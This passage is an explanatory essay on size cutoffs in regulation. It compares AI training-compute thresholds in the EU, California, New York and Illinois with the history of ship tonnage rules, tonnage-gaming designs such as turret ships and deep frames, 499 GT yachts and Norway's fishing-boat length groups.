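# Size thresholds in AI regulation and the lessons of ship tonnage and length cutoffs

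## Why rules use size cutoffs and how people respond to them

A size cutoff, or threshold, is the value of a measured quantity at which legal duties begin to apply. Ships have long had cutoffs in tonnage and length. Since 2023, some AI rules have had them too, mostly based on the number of calculations used to build a model. People can avoid the duties by staying below the cutoff. For example, a shipowner can order a small cargo ship of 1,599 tons or one of 1,600. These tons measure internal volume, not weight, and the second ship is only about 0.06% larger. But Barnes, in *The tonnage game*, reports a calculation that freight rates for the two could differ by as much as 20%.

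Barnes does not identify the calculation, or the trade and year it covers, so 20% looks more like the top of a range than a typical gap. Still, one ton of extra space is too little to explain a gap near that size, but rules on crews and safety equipment can explain it. Governments wrote these rules in paragraphs, each for ships above a stated tonnage, and a ship just over the cutoff falls under the stricter paragraph for as long as it trades. People in shipping call a vessel that measures just under a cutoff a paragraph ship. According to Barnes, many measure 199, 299, 499 or 1,599 tons.

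### Why lawmakers measure size

The lawmakers who set tonnage cutoffs wanted fewer collisions, drownings and oil spills. How likely these are depends on the state of the hull, the skill of the crew, the cargo and the weather, and no ministry can put all that on a certificate. Tonnage, a measure of the ship's volume, is much easier to record. A surveyor measures the ship once, the figure goes into the ship's papers, and an official in any port can read it. Lawmakers therefore use tonnage as a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the risk they want to reduce.

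Tonnage was a proxy long before safety law used it. Barnes traces it to the medieval wine trade, when a ship's size meant the number of barrels, or tuns, it could carry. Ports and canals still charge by volume because volume indicates how much a ship can earn.

Size thresholds in AI law are proxies for what a model will be able to do and how much harm it could cause, which are hard to observe. California's law on the most advanced models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), is unusually explicit about what makes a good proxy. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a database copy of the statute, the department must consider whether developers can tell before they start training a model that the law will cover them, how complicated that determination is, and whether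 anyone other than the developer can verify it. Similarly, a shipowner needs to know which rules will apply before construction starts, and rivals need to know that the same figure binds everyone.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, also notes that a cutoff set near the leading edge leaves out small companies, universities and individual researchers without a written exemption, because building a model at that scale costs millions of dollars.

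Lawmakers give up accuracy when they use a size cutoff. A well-run ship above the line may be safer than a neglected one below it. According to the same article, specialised models trained on chemical or biological data can be dangerous at a much smaller scale than a general language model. Users of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, used it to look for toxic molecules and had tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. The article recommends using a cutoff as a filter to decide which models need a closer look, rather than to determine how dangerous a model is, and having some way to update it.

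### Why a notch rewards stopping short

A cutoff gives people a strong reason to stay below it when exceeding it by even one unit adds a lump sum to the total cost of compliance. Such a cutoff is called a notch. If duties instead grew a little with each ton past the cutoff, an owner would gain little by stopping exactly there.

Suppose, for illustration, that each extra ton earns a shipowner $1,000 a year, and that reaching 1,600 tons brings duties that cost $200,000 a year. An owner whose trade would best suit a 1,700-ton ship would earn $101,000 more a year with it than with a 1,599-ton ship, but would spend $200,000 on the duties. The smaller ship therefore leaves the owner $99,000 a year better off. Exceeding the cutoff becomes profitable only above 1,799 tons.

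In general, an owner who would otherwise choose size *s* stops at the largest exempt size *c* whenever *v* × (*s* − *c*) is less than *F*, where *v* is the yearly value of a ton and *F* is the lump sum. If every owner faced the invented figures above, yards would build many ships of 1,599 tons, hardly any between 1,600 and 1,800, and about as many larger ships as before. Real gaps are less clean because owners differ in their trades and costs, but the owners who shrink their ships are still those whose preferred size is a little over the line. An owner who needs a ship three times as large pays the lump sum and builds it. Heavier duties widen the range of owners who shrink their ships, and a higher value on each extra ton narrows it.

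### Bunching and measurement gaming

An owner can stay below a size cutoff by building a smaller ship. When many owners do this, the result is called bunching, which means that there are more ships, firms or products just below a cutoff than one would expect without it. For example, an owner might build a coaster to 499 tons because stricter rules start at 500. The coaster has less room inside than a ship of 520 tons, and it breaks no rule. Barnes maintains that such ships are not unsafe.

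The owner can also keep the space but lower the ship's measured size. This is measurement gaming, which means reducing a measurement without reducing the size or risk that the rule is meant to address. In a famous case, the Suez Canal charged tolls under rules that an international commission drew up in 1873, using a tonnage that left out cargo space in any raised part of the ship above the main deck. From 1892 British yards built "turret ships", which carried some of their cargo in a raised section, narrower than the hull, above that deck, so owners earned freight on space that didn't count toward the toll. In 1911 the canal changed its measure, and construction stopped.

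The Suez toll had no cutoff. Owners paid by the ton, so they saved money on every ton the formula missed. This kind of gaming is possible whenever what a formula counts differs from what matters. Bunching below a cutoff will happen even when measurement is perfect, so it needs a different remedy. A better formula put an end to the turret ship, but it would not deter an owner from building a ship of a true 499 tons to stay below a 500-ton cutoff. Smoothing out the jump in costs at 500 tons would remove that incentive, but it would not have reduced the turret ship's advantage.

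Both kinds of response can occur in the same vessel. A designer who finds space that the formula does not count can fit a roomier ship under 500 tons, and it will appear in a ship register at 499 tons beside ships that really are small. We therefore cannot tell from a cluster of vessels at 499 tons alone which kind of response produced it.

### The main ship cutoffs

Most modern ship rules use gross tonnage (GT), a unitless measure of a ship's total enclosed volume defined by a 1969 convention, and a few use length. The table's rows up to 500 GT follow Barnes's list for ships on the UK register. The two higher rows come from international conventions: SOLAS (safety of life at sea), STCW (training and certification of seafarers) and MARPOL (pollution from ships).

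| Cutoff | Duties that begin there |
|---|---|
| 24 metres in length (ships built since 21 July 1968), or 150 GT | Load line certificate, which concerns how deep the ship may sit in the water |
| 300 GT | On international voyages, a safety radio certificate |
| 400 GT | Certificates for oil pollution, air pollution and anti-fouling paint; international tonnage certificate |
| 500 GT | On international voyages, certificates for safety equipment, safety construction and safety management, and a document setting the minimum safe crew |
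| 3,000 GT | Higher certificates for masters and chief mates (STCW); a voyage data recorder, the ship's "black box" (SOLAS) |
| 5,000 GT | Yearly reporting of fuel consumption (MARPOL) |

A ship that trades abroad needs four more documents once it reaches 500 GT, and Barnes notes that smaller ships also need less highly qualified deck and engineer officers. HandyBulk's *What is Paragraph Ship?*, a guide on a commercial shipping site, notes that ships of 499 and 501 GT may be almost identical in cargo service but face different regulatory burdens. The table omits the 1,600-ton line because it comes from older rules. The 1978 version of STCW used that line to separate grades of officers' certificates, and a 1995 revision moved it to 3,000 GT.

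### The main AI cutoffs

The AI rules base their cutoffs on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The kind of model behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights through repeated calculations over huge quantities of text and other data until the model's predictions improve. One elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the number of these operations used to train the model. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* compares computing operations to the movements of beads on an abacus.

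Training compute is a total number of operations, which *The role of compute thresholds* likens to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance is measured in operations per second and corresponds to the car's speed. US export controls on AI chips use performance cutoffs. The two measures are easy to confuse. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI laws, mistakenly describes the unit in the state laws as operations "per second".

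The EU's cutoff is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. A chip running continuously at a thousand trillion operations per second would take about 317 years to reach that cutoff. Ten thousand such chips would reach 10^26 FLOP, the cutoff in the American laws, in about 116 days.

Lawmakers chose training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, though the relationship is loose. Prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, but particular skills can appear in jumps, and developers can add to a model's skills after training with far less compute. A recital of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act site's *AI Act Documents*, accordingly calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

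| Rule | Cutoff | What begins there | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "high impact capabilities", with duties to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; second tier above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency and incident reports; in the second tier, also a published safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 |
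| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same two cutoffs as California | Similar duties, with incident reports due in 72 hours instead of California's 15 days | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two cutoffs as California | Similar duties; in the second tier, also a yearly independent audit | Signed; first duties from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reporting to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

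The European figure works differently from the others. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* (text as consolidated on 27 July 2026) shows that crossing 10^25 creates a presumption. The European Commission can also classify a model below that figure as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so staying under the line does not guarantee that a developer escapes the duties. The Commission can also change the number as algorithms and hardware improve.

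President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first rule anywhere to set a compute cutoff. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but states still use its figure. CSIS traces the high cutoffs in later state bills to the order. California, New York and Illinois all define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including computation used for later fine-tuning.

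The three states also have a second cutoff, based on revenue. A company with a model over the 10^26 compute cutoff and revenue of $400 million must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, but it need not publish a safety framework. The heavier duties apply at $500 million, counting affiliates' revenue, in the preceding calendar year. New York's original law also used compute to define a large developer, but an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The revenue cutoff matters more in Illinois than in the other two states because Illinois requires large developers to hire outside auditors, which no earlier US law had done, according to Latham & Watkins'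 *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

These cutoffs currently catch few models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful exceed 10^26, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 if the threshold stays the same. However, the threshold may change. A bipartisan draft in Congress would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in June in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still has to make.

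## How ships were designed to measure under tonnage cutoffs

Before the 1969 convention introduced gross tonnage, most shipping countries used register tonnage, which expresses internal volume in units of 100 cubic feet and excludes many spaces. American owners can still choose it for many domestic rules. Under register tonnage, designers kept large spaces but made them qualify for exclusion. Gross tonnage excludes few spaces, so designers have had to cut space that earns no revenue or put cargo on open decks, which the formula does not count.

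### Moorsom's method and its exceptions

Register tonnage began as an attempt to stop tonnage rules from distorting ships. Several British commissions studied the problem between 1821 and 1849. The last, under George Moorsom, proposed assessing ships by their internal capacity, because that determines how much merchandise they can stow. Parliament adopted the method in the Merchant Shipping Act of 1854, and by 1885 the United States, Japan and most European shipping nations had adopted it too. This history comes from *Short study on the 1969 TM Convention's impacts on crew well-being* (2012), which R. Baumler of the World Maritime University wrote for the International Transport Workers' Federation. The federation represents seafarers' unions, and its trust paid for the study. The funding matters because the study also attacks the 1969 measure at length.

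The United States still uses a version of Moorsom's method, and the online edition of its federal regulations, eCFR's *Measurement of Vessels*, sets out the steps. A surveyor divides the length of the hull into an even number of equal parts, from 6 in the smallest vessels to 16 in those over 250 feet. At each division the surveyor measures the depth and a series of breadths, and works out the area of that cross-section. The areas then go into Simpson's rule, a standard way to estimate the volume of a curved body:

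*V* = (*h* / 3) × (*A*₁ + 4*A*₂ + 2*A*₃ + … + 4*A*ₙ₋₁ + *A*ₙ)

Here *h* is the distance between neighbouring sections, and *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are their areas from bow to stern. Dividing the volume in cubic feet by 100 gives register tons. The surveyor then adds the spaces between decks and in the superstructure (the structures above the main hull), except any that are exempt.

The arithmetic is sound, but designers lowered the measured tonnage through its inputs: the points between which the surveyor measures and the list of spaces that count.

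Governments also excluded some spaces from tonnage to serve their own aims. A British act of 1867 let owners lower a ship's register tonnage by housing the crew decently. It deducted crew quarters that gave each seaman at least 72 cubic feet of space and 12 square feet of floor, provided they had light, ventilation and a privy and were kept free of cargo. Other countries added deductions to suit their own fleets, and the United States amended its rules eight times between 1882 and 1966. By the late 1960s, according to the International Transport Workers' Federation study, the rules had become so complicated that surveyors could interpret them in different ways.

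The American rules now deduct crew cabins from net tonnage, which represents earning capacity, but not from gross tonnage, which most federal shipping laws use for their cutoffs. The rules do exclude many other spaces from gross tonnage, including galleys, wheelhouses, steering gear, shared toilets and machinery rooms above the uppermost complete deck, along with tanks that hold only ballast water. They also exclude passenger cabins, lounges and dining rooms that are at least one deck higher than the uppermost complete deck. A passenger vessel can thus have several decks of accommodation that add nothing to its gross register tonnage.

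### Tonnage openings and deep frames

A structure that is open to the weather is also exempt. This makes some sense, since a space exposed to rain and spray is less useful for cargo. But the rules in the eCFR define "open" by dimensions. A deckhouse counts as open, for example, if its front or back wall has a hole at least four feet wide and five feet high, known in the trade as a tonnage opening. The owner may cover the hole with a plate, as long as only hook bolts set at least a foot apart hold it on and nobody seals it with caulking or a gasket.

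Phil Essex, a tonnage consultant, told Marine Link's boatbuilding trade article *Shipbuilding Regulations* (2014) that a well-placed opening in a passenger vessel could exempt a whole tier of superstructure from tonnage measurement. The article complains that the opening makes the vessel neither smaller nor safer. One of its photographs shows an opening built into a watertight door frame, which makes the door less watertight. The article adds that customers now come to shipyards expecting a vessel to measure under 100 tons, whatever its physical size.

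Older cargo ships could use a similar opening in the top deck, which then became a "shelter deck". The opening had to be at least four feet long and at least half as wide as the ship. The whole space between the two decks was exempt if the deck below could close watertight and the interior walls also had openings.

Deep framing reduces a ship's measured dimensions without changing the outside of the hull. Frames are the ribs that stiffen a hull, and the surveyor measures to their inner faces rather than to the outer plating, so deeper frames produce smaller measurements. In a hypothetical hull section 40 feet wide and 12 feet deep, with frames six inches deep at the sides and bottom, the surveyor records 39 feet by 11.5 feet, or about 449 square feet. With frames three feet deep, the surveyor records 34 feet by 9 feet, or 306 square feet, which is almost a third less.

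The builder doesn't have to make every frame deep. The current rules let the surveyor use every second frame, choosing the set that gives the smaller area, if the frames in that set are no more than four feet apart.

The US Coast Guard's *Alternate Convention Tonnage* (1998), a notice asking for comments on reform, estimated that these features added as much as 10 to 15 percent to building costs where designers used them extensively. The extra frames can add steel without adding strength, make the empty ship much heavier and leave areas of wasted space. The notice gives no calculation, and the Coast Guard was making a case for change, so the figure is best read as an upper range. However, Coastal Transportation (1998), a Seattle shipping company, also reported added costs, telling the agency that its vessels carried extra steel in place of cargo and that tonnage reduction raised its fuel,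 maintenance and construction bills.

Deep frames can also hinder rescue. If a hole through a frame is too large, the surveyor must treat the frame material above and inboard of it as missing, which raises the tonnage. The limit for a round hole is 18 inches across. It dates from the early twentieth century and rests partly on the idea that a real frame should hinder people and cargo from passing through. When the Coast Guard revised its rules, a commenter asked for larger openings so that rescuers could reach people inside the hull. The Coast Guard's *Tonnage Regulations Amendments* (2016) acknowledged the benefit but refused the exception, allowing only somewhat larger oval holes in more places. The Coast Guard refused because the change would have more than doubled the size of the openings and could have led to larger vessels under the safety rules for small ones.

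Another commenter proposed that safety improvements should never add to tonnage. The Coast Guard rejected that as well, because a bulky improvement might then keep a vessel below a cutoff it would otherwise cross. Owners have a reason to leave out a safety feature if it counts toward tonnage, but exempting it gives designers another space to exploit. Moorsom's successors had repeatedly chosen exemption, which led to the tonnage opening.

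### Turret ships and the Suez toll

Designers also exploited tonnage measures where there was no cutoff. Turret ships, for example, were designed to pay lower Suez Canal tolls. The Doxford yard built about 176 before the canal changed its measure in 1911, according to Barnes, and other yards built a few under licence. In 1896 the Ropner yard at Stockton-on-Tees built the *Trunkby*, the first "trunk ship", whose raised section was angular rather than rounded like the turret ship's.

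Turret ships lowered their owners' tolls without clearly being worse ships. Builders considered them strong along their length, and they needed less steel than ordinary hulls. Their main drawback was small hatches, which slowed cargo handling. Deep framing, by contrast, adds steel and makes a ship worse at its job. The harm from measurement gaming therefore depends on which design features lower the measurement.

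### The 1969 formula

By the mid-twentieth century, the same ship could have one tonnage under its own flag, another at Suez and a third at Panama. Governments had discussed a common measure since 1925. In 1959 the United Nations' new shipping body, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), set up a sub-committee to develop one that would not "hamper good design or militate against seaworthiness". A conference in London adopted a convention on the new measure in 1969. It came into force in July 1982, and existing ships had twelve more years to change over.

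The convention replaced the long lists of exemptions with a short formula for gross tonnage:

GT = *K*₁ × *V*, where *K*₁ = 0.2 + 0.02 log₁₀ *V*

*V* is the total volume of all enclosed spaces in cubic metres, except a few open to the sea or weather. The logarithm makes *K*₁ rise slowly with size, from 0.26 for a ship of 1,000 cubic metres to 0.30 for one of 100,000. The drafters included this factor to keep the new figures near the old ones. The International Transport Workers' Federation study misprints the 0.02 as 0.2, which would raise the calculated tonnage of a 499 GT ship to about 1,600 GT.

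For a ship with 1,880 cubic metres of enclosed space, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The logarithm of 1,880 is about 3.274.
2. Multiplying by 0.02 and adding 0.2 gives a *K*₁ of about 0.2655.
3. Multiplying 0.2655 by 1,880 gives about 499 GT.

Adding about 4 cubic metres, roughly the volume of a small shower room, brings the ship to 500 GT. At that size, a cargo ship on international voyages needs extra safety certificates.

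The old measure could leave out most of a ship's enclosed space. In one example from the Coast Guard's 1998 notice, a 192-foot passenger vessel designed to measure under 100 register tons came to about 2,100 GT. Under the formula, 2,100 GT corresponds to roughly 7,570 cubic metres, or 267,000 cubic feet. A hundred register tons is 10,000 cubic feet, so the register tonnage covered less than 4% of the vessel's enclosed space. Most ships were far less extreme, and the Coast Guard notes that a freight vessel of 175 register tons might also measure 175 GT.

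Under the new measure, a tonnage opening no longer excludes a deckhouse from a ship's tonnage, because a space can count as enclosed even if it has an opening. Deep frames no longer reduce tonnage either, because the surveyor measures to the plating. The Coast Guard therefore said that designers could not manipulate the convention measure with tonnage-reduction techniques, which is true of the techniques it had in mind.

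### What designers cut and what they moved

An owner can still lower a ship's GT by making its enclosed spaces smaller. Because the formula gives the same weight to a cubic metre of hold, cabin or engine room, the cheapest cubic metres to lose are those that earn no freight. The International Transport Workers' Federation study lists what designers cut:

- **Crew space.** Cabins rarely exceed the minimum height in international labour rules, which was 198 cm at the time, and ships often have no spare berths for trainees.
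- **Engine rooms and stores.** Cramped machinery spaces make repairs, firefighting and escape harder, and small stores leave less room for spare parts.
- **Freeboard.** This is the height of the deck above the waterline. A lower deck encloses less volume, but the sea reaches it sooner when the ship leans.
- **The forecastle.** This raised structure at the bow keeps heavy seas off the first hatches. Many newer ships have it again, after its absence caused serious trouble, and governments amended the load line convention in 2005 to deal with low bows.

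Tonnage was not the only reason for these changes. Builders had begun to drop the deck's upward curve towards the bow, for practical reasons, before the convention took effect. Baumler concedes that nobody had yet measured how much accommodation had shrunk. The formula clearly creates an incentive, but the study does not separate its effect from that of ordinary cost-cutting.

Port charges based on GT also give owners a reason to keep tonnage low, even when a ship is nowhere near a cutoff. In 2011 Antwerp charged container ships at least 0.5592 euros per GT, so an owner saved a little with every cabin the designer left out, whether the ship measured 499 GT or 700. This is one reason several governments have proposed basing port charges on other measures.

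Carrying cargo on deck is measurement gaming in the same sense as the turret ship, because the vessel carries a load that its certificate omits. A container on the open deck takes up none of the enclosed volume it would occupy in the hold. The first container line had opened only in 1966, and the 1969 conference discussed deck cargo but left it out of the formula. Container ships have since carried as much as two-thirds of their cargo on deck, according to a 2006 Lloyd's List article that Baumler quotes. The Panama Canal responded by including deck loads in its own charges.

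### The *Dongedijk* and the question of safety

The small container ship *Dongedijk* shows how these choices can combine. The ship leaned as it began a turn in calm conditions. Its deck was so close to the water that a lean of only five degrees brought the sea aboard, and the ship then leaned beyond 20 degrees. Containers went under and began to fill, and water entered the engine room through the vents. In a report that Baumler quotes, the Dutch research institute MARIN attributes the accident to overloading, the ship's trim (how level it sat from bow to stern) and the change of course.

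Ernst Vossnack, a member of a Dutch expert panel on the case, called the ship "a victim of the Gross Tonnage Rules". Lloyd's List reported in December 2001 that a safer layout would have put one more tier of containers below deck and raised the freeboard. This layout would also have increased the ship's gross tonnage by 30%, from 2,926 to 3,800, and Lloyd's List concluded that no shipyard could sell such a design.

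At Antwerp's 2011 rate, an extra 874 GT would cost about €490 each time the port charged the ship. A ship that paid a similar charge 200 times a year would spend about €98,000 more. The larger ship would also have crossed 3,000 GT, the size at which masters and chief mates need higher certificates. But Vossnack's complaint is about tonnage rules in general, and we can only guess whether the owner was trying to stay under 3,000 GT.

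Both the design and the overloading contributed to the sinking of the *Dongedijk*, which might have made the turn safely with a lighter load or survived the overloading with a higher deck. Baumler's more careful claim is that ships built to the legal minimum leave no margin for ordinary mistakes. Such mistakes are fairly common. After the container ship *MSC Napoli* got into difficulty, investigators found that a fifth of the containers on deck differed from their declared weight by more than three tons.

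Barnes considers paragraph ships "not unsafe" but offers no accident figures to support this view. The International Transport Workers' Federation, which has a stake in larger crew quarters, bases its study on cases and reasoning about design. Neither source compares losses among ships just below a cutoff with losses among similar ships above it.

The two positions are also more compatible than they sound, because a paragraph ship can meet every rule that applies to it and still have a smaller safety margin than a roomier ship. The evidence supports a loss of safety margin in small container ships with low decks and high stacks of cargo. There is much less evidence of one in coasters that are short but normally proportioned.

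### Yachts at 499 GT

The 500 GT threshold also applies to large yachts, and their designers talk openly about the drawbacks of staying below it. According to *The 500GT dilemma* (Mower, 2026), an article in a yachting magazine, 156 of the 932 yachts under 500 GT on order for 2026 were intended to measure 499 GT. Yachts used to reach 500 GT at about 43 to 45 metres in length, but some are now 50 metres or longer and still measure less than 500 GT.

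Gregory Marshall, a Canadian naval architect, told Mower that his office billed 64,000 hours of design and engineering in a year and spent 20,000 of them, almost a third, keeping yachts under 500 GT. He estimates that exceeding the limit adds $150,000 to $160,000 a year for crew, paperwork and a manager ashore, which he considers almost insignificant beside a superyacht's other costs. An additional 100 GT might add $5 million to the cost of building a yacht, but he thinks the yacht would be worth much more. His office has twice designed yachts of about 55 metres to stay under the limit, which he calls a mistake.

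If Marshall's figures are typical, running costs rise too little at 500 GT to explain so much effort to stay below it. Brokers may be part of the reason. Mower describes the belief that yachts under 500 GT are cheaper to build and run as a myth of "dock talk", and the designer Sergio Cutolo agrees that brokers promote the limit as a way to save money. Simple, smaller yachts may well be cheaper, but it is a mistake to expect the same saving from a 50-metre yacht that needs thousands of hours of engineering to measure 499 GT. A cutoff can therefore attract people who overestimate what it saves them, as well as people who have calculated the saving.

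Keeping a yacht under the limit means giving up interior space. Cutolo says that a typical five-cabin yacht under the limit can have at most 2.15 metres of headroom. One of Cutolo's clients, on seeing the plans for a long-range yacht, asked where the refrigerators were. The hull also tends to be shallower, which puts the engine's air intakes so close to the sea that designers must add ways to keep water out.

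Newer safety and pollution rules make it harder to keep a yacht under the cutoff. Thom Conboy, who sells yachts, says that larger crew cabins and exhaust-cleaning equipment take up 25 to 50 GT in a modern yacht, and no exemption covers them. An owner who wants to stay at 499 GT has to take that volume out of the guests' rooms. Crew cabins may be better than they once were, because a separate rule sets their minimum size.

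Designers also exploit gaps in how GT is measured. An enclosed locker on deck counts towards GT, but one with grilles for sides can be excluded if enough of it is open. Marshall says this is perfectly legal, but that on a crossing "your storage becomes a washing machine". Several builders use the same method for the garage that holds the yacht's tender, its small boat, and the crew then spend more time cleaning the tender and maintaining the hatches. Like the earlier tonnage opening, these designs use a hole to exclude useful space from the measurement.

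Other yachts really are smaller inside. The 58.5-metre *Phi* has a narrow hull, which its owner wanted for speed and range. The 50-metre *Almax* uses fuel cells for some of its power and needs less room for engines.

Flag states, the countries that register vessels, are starting to count some spaces toward tonnage that they used to leave out. Some no longer exempt storage inside walls. Cutolo reports that they have even begun to count the space between the superstructure and the decorative plates beside it.

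An owner who keeps a yacht under 500 GT avoids fire-safety requirements as well as paperwork. Cutolo says that below 500 GT, only the engine room needs fireproof walls and a built-in firefighting system. Above 500 GT, the yacht needs fire insulation around the galley, sprinklers or a water-mist system throughout, fireproof escape routes and an emergency generator above the waterline. A yacht can therefore be as long as a larger vessel and carry as many guests, but have the fire protection of a smaller one.

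### The American attempt to replace the old measure

The United States joined the 1969 convention but had hundreds of laws and regulations with cutoffs in register tons. Applying the same numbers to gross tonnage would have immediately moved many vessels into stricter classes. The 192-foot passenger vessel, which measured just under a 100-ton cutoff, would have measured 21 times that cutoff. Congress therefore adopted the new measure in 1986 but kept the old one as an option so that vessels in domestic commerce would not be "adversely affected", according to notes in the U.S. Code (2023). In a provision of the same law, reproduced on govinfo, Congress also ordered a study of how far the domestic cutoffs would have to rise under the new measure.

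Owners of new vessels could now ask for both measurements. International rules used the convention figure, while domestic cutoffs from before July 1994 used the register figure if the vessel had one. As a result, an owner could pay for deep frames to satisfy American rules and end up with a vessel that was large, heavy and inefficient by the standards of foreign competitors.

The Coast Guard responded by trying to make the old measure unattractive. In 1996 it gained authority to set alternate cutoffs in GT, high enough that a ship of ordinary design would face the same rules as a similar-sized ship with deep frames and tonnage openings. Owners could keep using register tonnage, but few would have a reason to pay for it.

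The Coast Guard began with offshore supply vessels, which carry people and equipment to oil and gas platforms. By law these had to be under 500 register tons. In December 1996 the Coast Guard added an alternate limit of 6,000 GT. An owner who used it could leave out the extra steel and still build a large vessel. Under the current rules, a vessel that uses an alternate cutoff may not also have a register tonnage.

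Extending the idea to other ships proved much harder. Designers had reduced the register tonnage of some vessel types much more than others, so no single conversion would work. In its 1998 notice, the Coast Guard gave the example of a small passenger vessel that measures 99 register tons and 499 GT. If the agency raised the limit for small passenger vessels from 100 register tons to 500 GT, the vessel would still count as small. But a separate law on crews would require two licensed mates at 499 GT and none at 99 register tons, so the owner would keep the old measure.

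Raising the crew law's cutoffs would not solve this, because that law applies to nearly all commercial vessels. A freight vessel with few exempt spaces might have almost the same tonnage under both measures, so a higher cutoff would let it sail with fewer mates than before. Seafarers' licences raised a similar problem, since they depend on the tonnage of the ships in which a person has served. For licences, the international rules on seafarers' training already suggested 500 GT as the equivalent of 200 register tons and 3,000 GT as the equivalent of 1,600.

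Coastal Transportation proposed that the Coast Guard set each alternate cutoff by finding the largest vessel of each type under the register-ton cutoff and tripling its GT to allow for growth. The Coast Guard had done roughly the same for supply vessels. If the largest vessel under 500 register tons measured 2,000 GT, the alternate cutoff would be 6,000 GT. This would have drawn owners away from the old measure, but it would also have let every vessel of that type be three times as large as the most extreme example of tonnage reduction.

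The company also suggested a waiver. If an owner could show that deep frames and openings would bring a design to the desired register tonnage, the owner would receive that tonnage without building them. This would save steel and keep the same vessels under the same rules, but it would mean admitting that register tonnage no longer described the ship. The company warned that "the game will go on" without some change.

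In 2016, eighteen years after the notice, the Coast Guard wrote that features which "artificially reduce" tonnage were still common practice and that American maritime businesses generally accepted them. In July 2026, the federal regulations still included the old measure and the authority to set alternate cutoffs.

The 6,000 GT cutoff for supply vessels remained in use, and the Federal Register rule *Alternate Tonnage Threshold for Oil Spill Response Vessels* (2012) extended it to supply vessels that also respond to oil spills. Without this extension, those vessels would have had to meet the much higher standards for tankers.

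By then, even a limit of 6,000 GT had become too low. Oil companies had moved farther offshore and wanted larger support vessels, which other countries allowed (Maritime Reporter, 2014). In 2010 Congress abolished the maximum size and kept 6,000 GT as the point where stricter rules begin. The Coast Guard's *Offshore Supply Vessels of at Least 6000 GT ITC* (2014) set those rules. New supply vessels of that size need international safety and pollution certificates even if they never leave American waters, because they carry more oil and people and are harder to manoeuvre near a platform. The Coast Guard expected no added cost, since owners would meet the international standards anyway to compete for work abroad.

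Unlike the rest of the fleet, supply vessels had their own safety rules, so the Coast Guard could change their cutoff without loosening the rules for freighters or ferries. Coastal Transportation had argued in 1998 that most operators of the new supply vessels could not have run them without separate rules.

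## How length cutoffs changed fishing boats

Fisheries authorities use size cutoffs mainly to share out fish. A cargo ship that crosses a tonnage cutoff takes on extra duties, which its owner can pay for, but a fishing boat that crosses a length cutoff may lose its place in a fishery or its share of the quota (the amount of fish a boat or group of boats is allowed to catch). Where such a limit is strict, even an owner who wants a much longer boat keeps to the permitted length and makes the boat as big as possible within it.

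The best evidence of how length cutoffs change fishing boats comes from Norway. The country divides much of its coastal fleet by length, and in 2008 it replaced the length limit for the largest coastal boats with a limit on the size of the hold, where a boat keeps its catch.

### Why a limit on length produces broad boats

*Strukturendringer i kystflåten* (Nyrud and Dreyer, 2023), a study of the coastal fleet, says that Norwegian rules originally separated boats by size mainly to prevent conflicts on the fishing grounds. When the government later capped total catches and gave each vessel a share, it used length to divide the quotas among groups of boats. Length was easy to measure and administer, and officials already had the figures, according to a fishing newspaper article, *Vil ha stortstilt forlenging* (Erlandsen, 2004). Tonnage would have been harder to use for small boats, because Norway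 requires an official tonnage certificate only above 15 metres (*Gruppeinndeling i kystfiskeflåten og relevante størrelsesbegrensninger*, a 2022 government consultation paper on how to group the fleet).

But a boat's ability to catch fish also depends on its hold, deck, engine and gear. If the length can't grow, a designer can enlarge the hull only by making it wider or deeper. Coastal boats are usually at least three times as long as they are wide, so a boat of 10.98 metres would normally have a beam, or width, of at most 3.66 metres. Widening it to 4.28 metres adds 17% to the deck area and, if the depth stays the same, to the volume. The owner can increase the boat's fishing capacity further by deepening the hull or fitting a larger engine. Stopping at 10.98 metres is an example of bunching, and adding beam is an example of measurement gaming.

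A short, broad hull also needs more energy to push through the water. A moving boat makes waves that get longer as it speeds up, and resistance climbs steeply when they are about as long as the boat's waterline. As a rule of thumb, the speed in knots at which this happens is about 2.43 times the square root of the waterline length in metres. That is about 8 knots for an 11-metre waterline, 9.4 knots for 15 metres and 11 knots for 21 metres. Extra beam makes the waves bigger, so it adds the most resistance at high speed.

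### Norway's paragraph boats

The Norwegian system, called the Finnmark model, dates from 2002–2003. It covers the main coastal fishery for cod, haddock and saithe north of 62 degrees, which is closed to anyone without fishing rights. The model now has four length groups: under 11 metres, 11 to 15, 15 to 21, and 21 and over. An owner may buy quota from another boat and combine it with their own only if both boats are in the same group. This rule is meant to keep quota from moving from small boats to large ones.

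A quota's group depends on the length of the boat that held it on a past date, but for years the government let owners move quotas to longer boats. By 2019, about a quarter of the boats fishing on quota from the smallest group were longer than that group's limit. The government tightened its practice that July.

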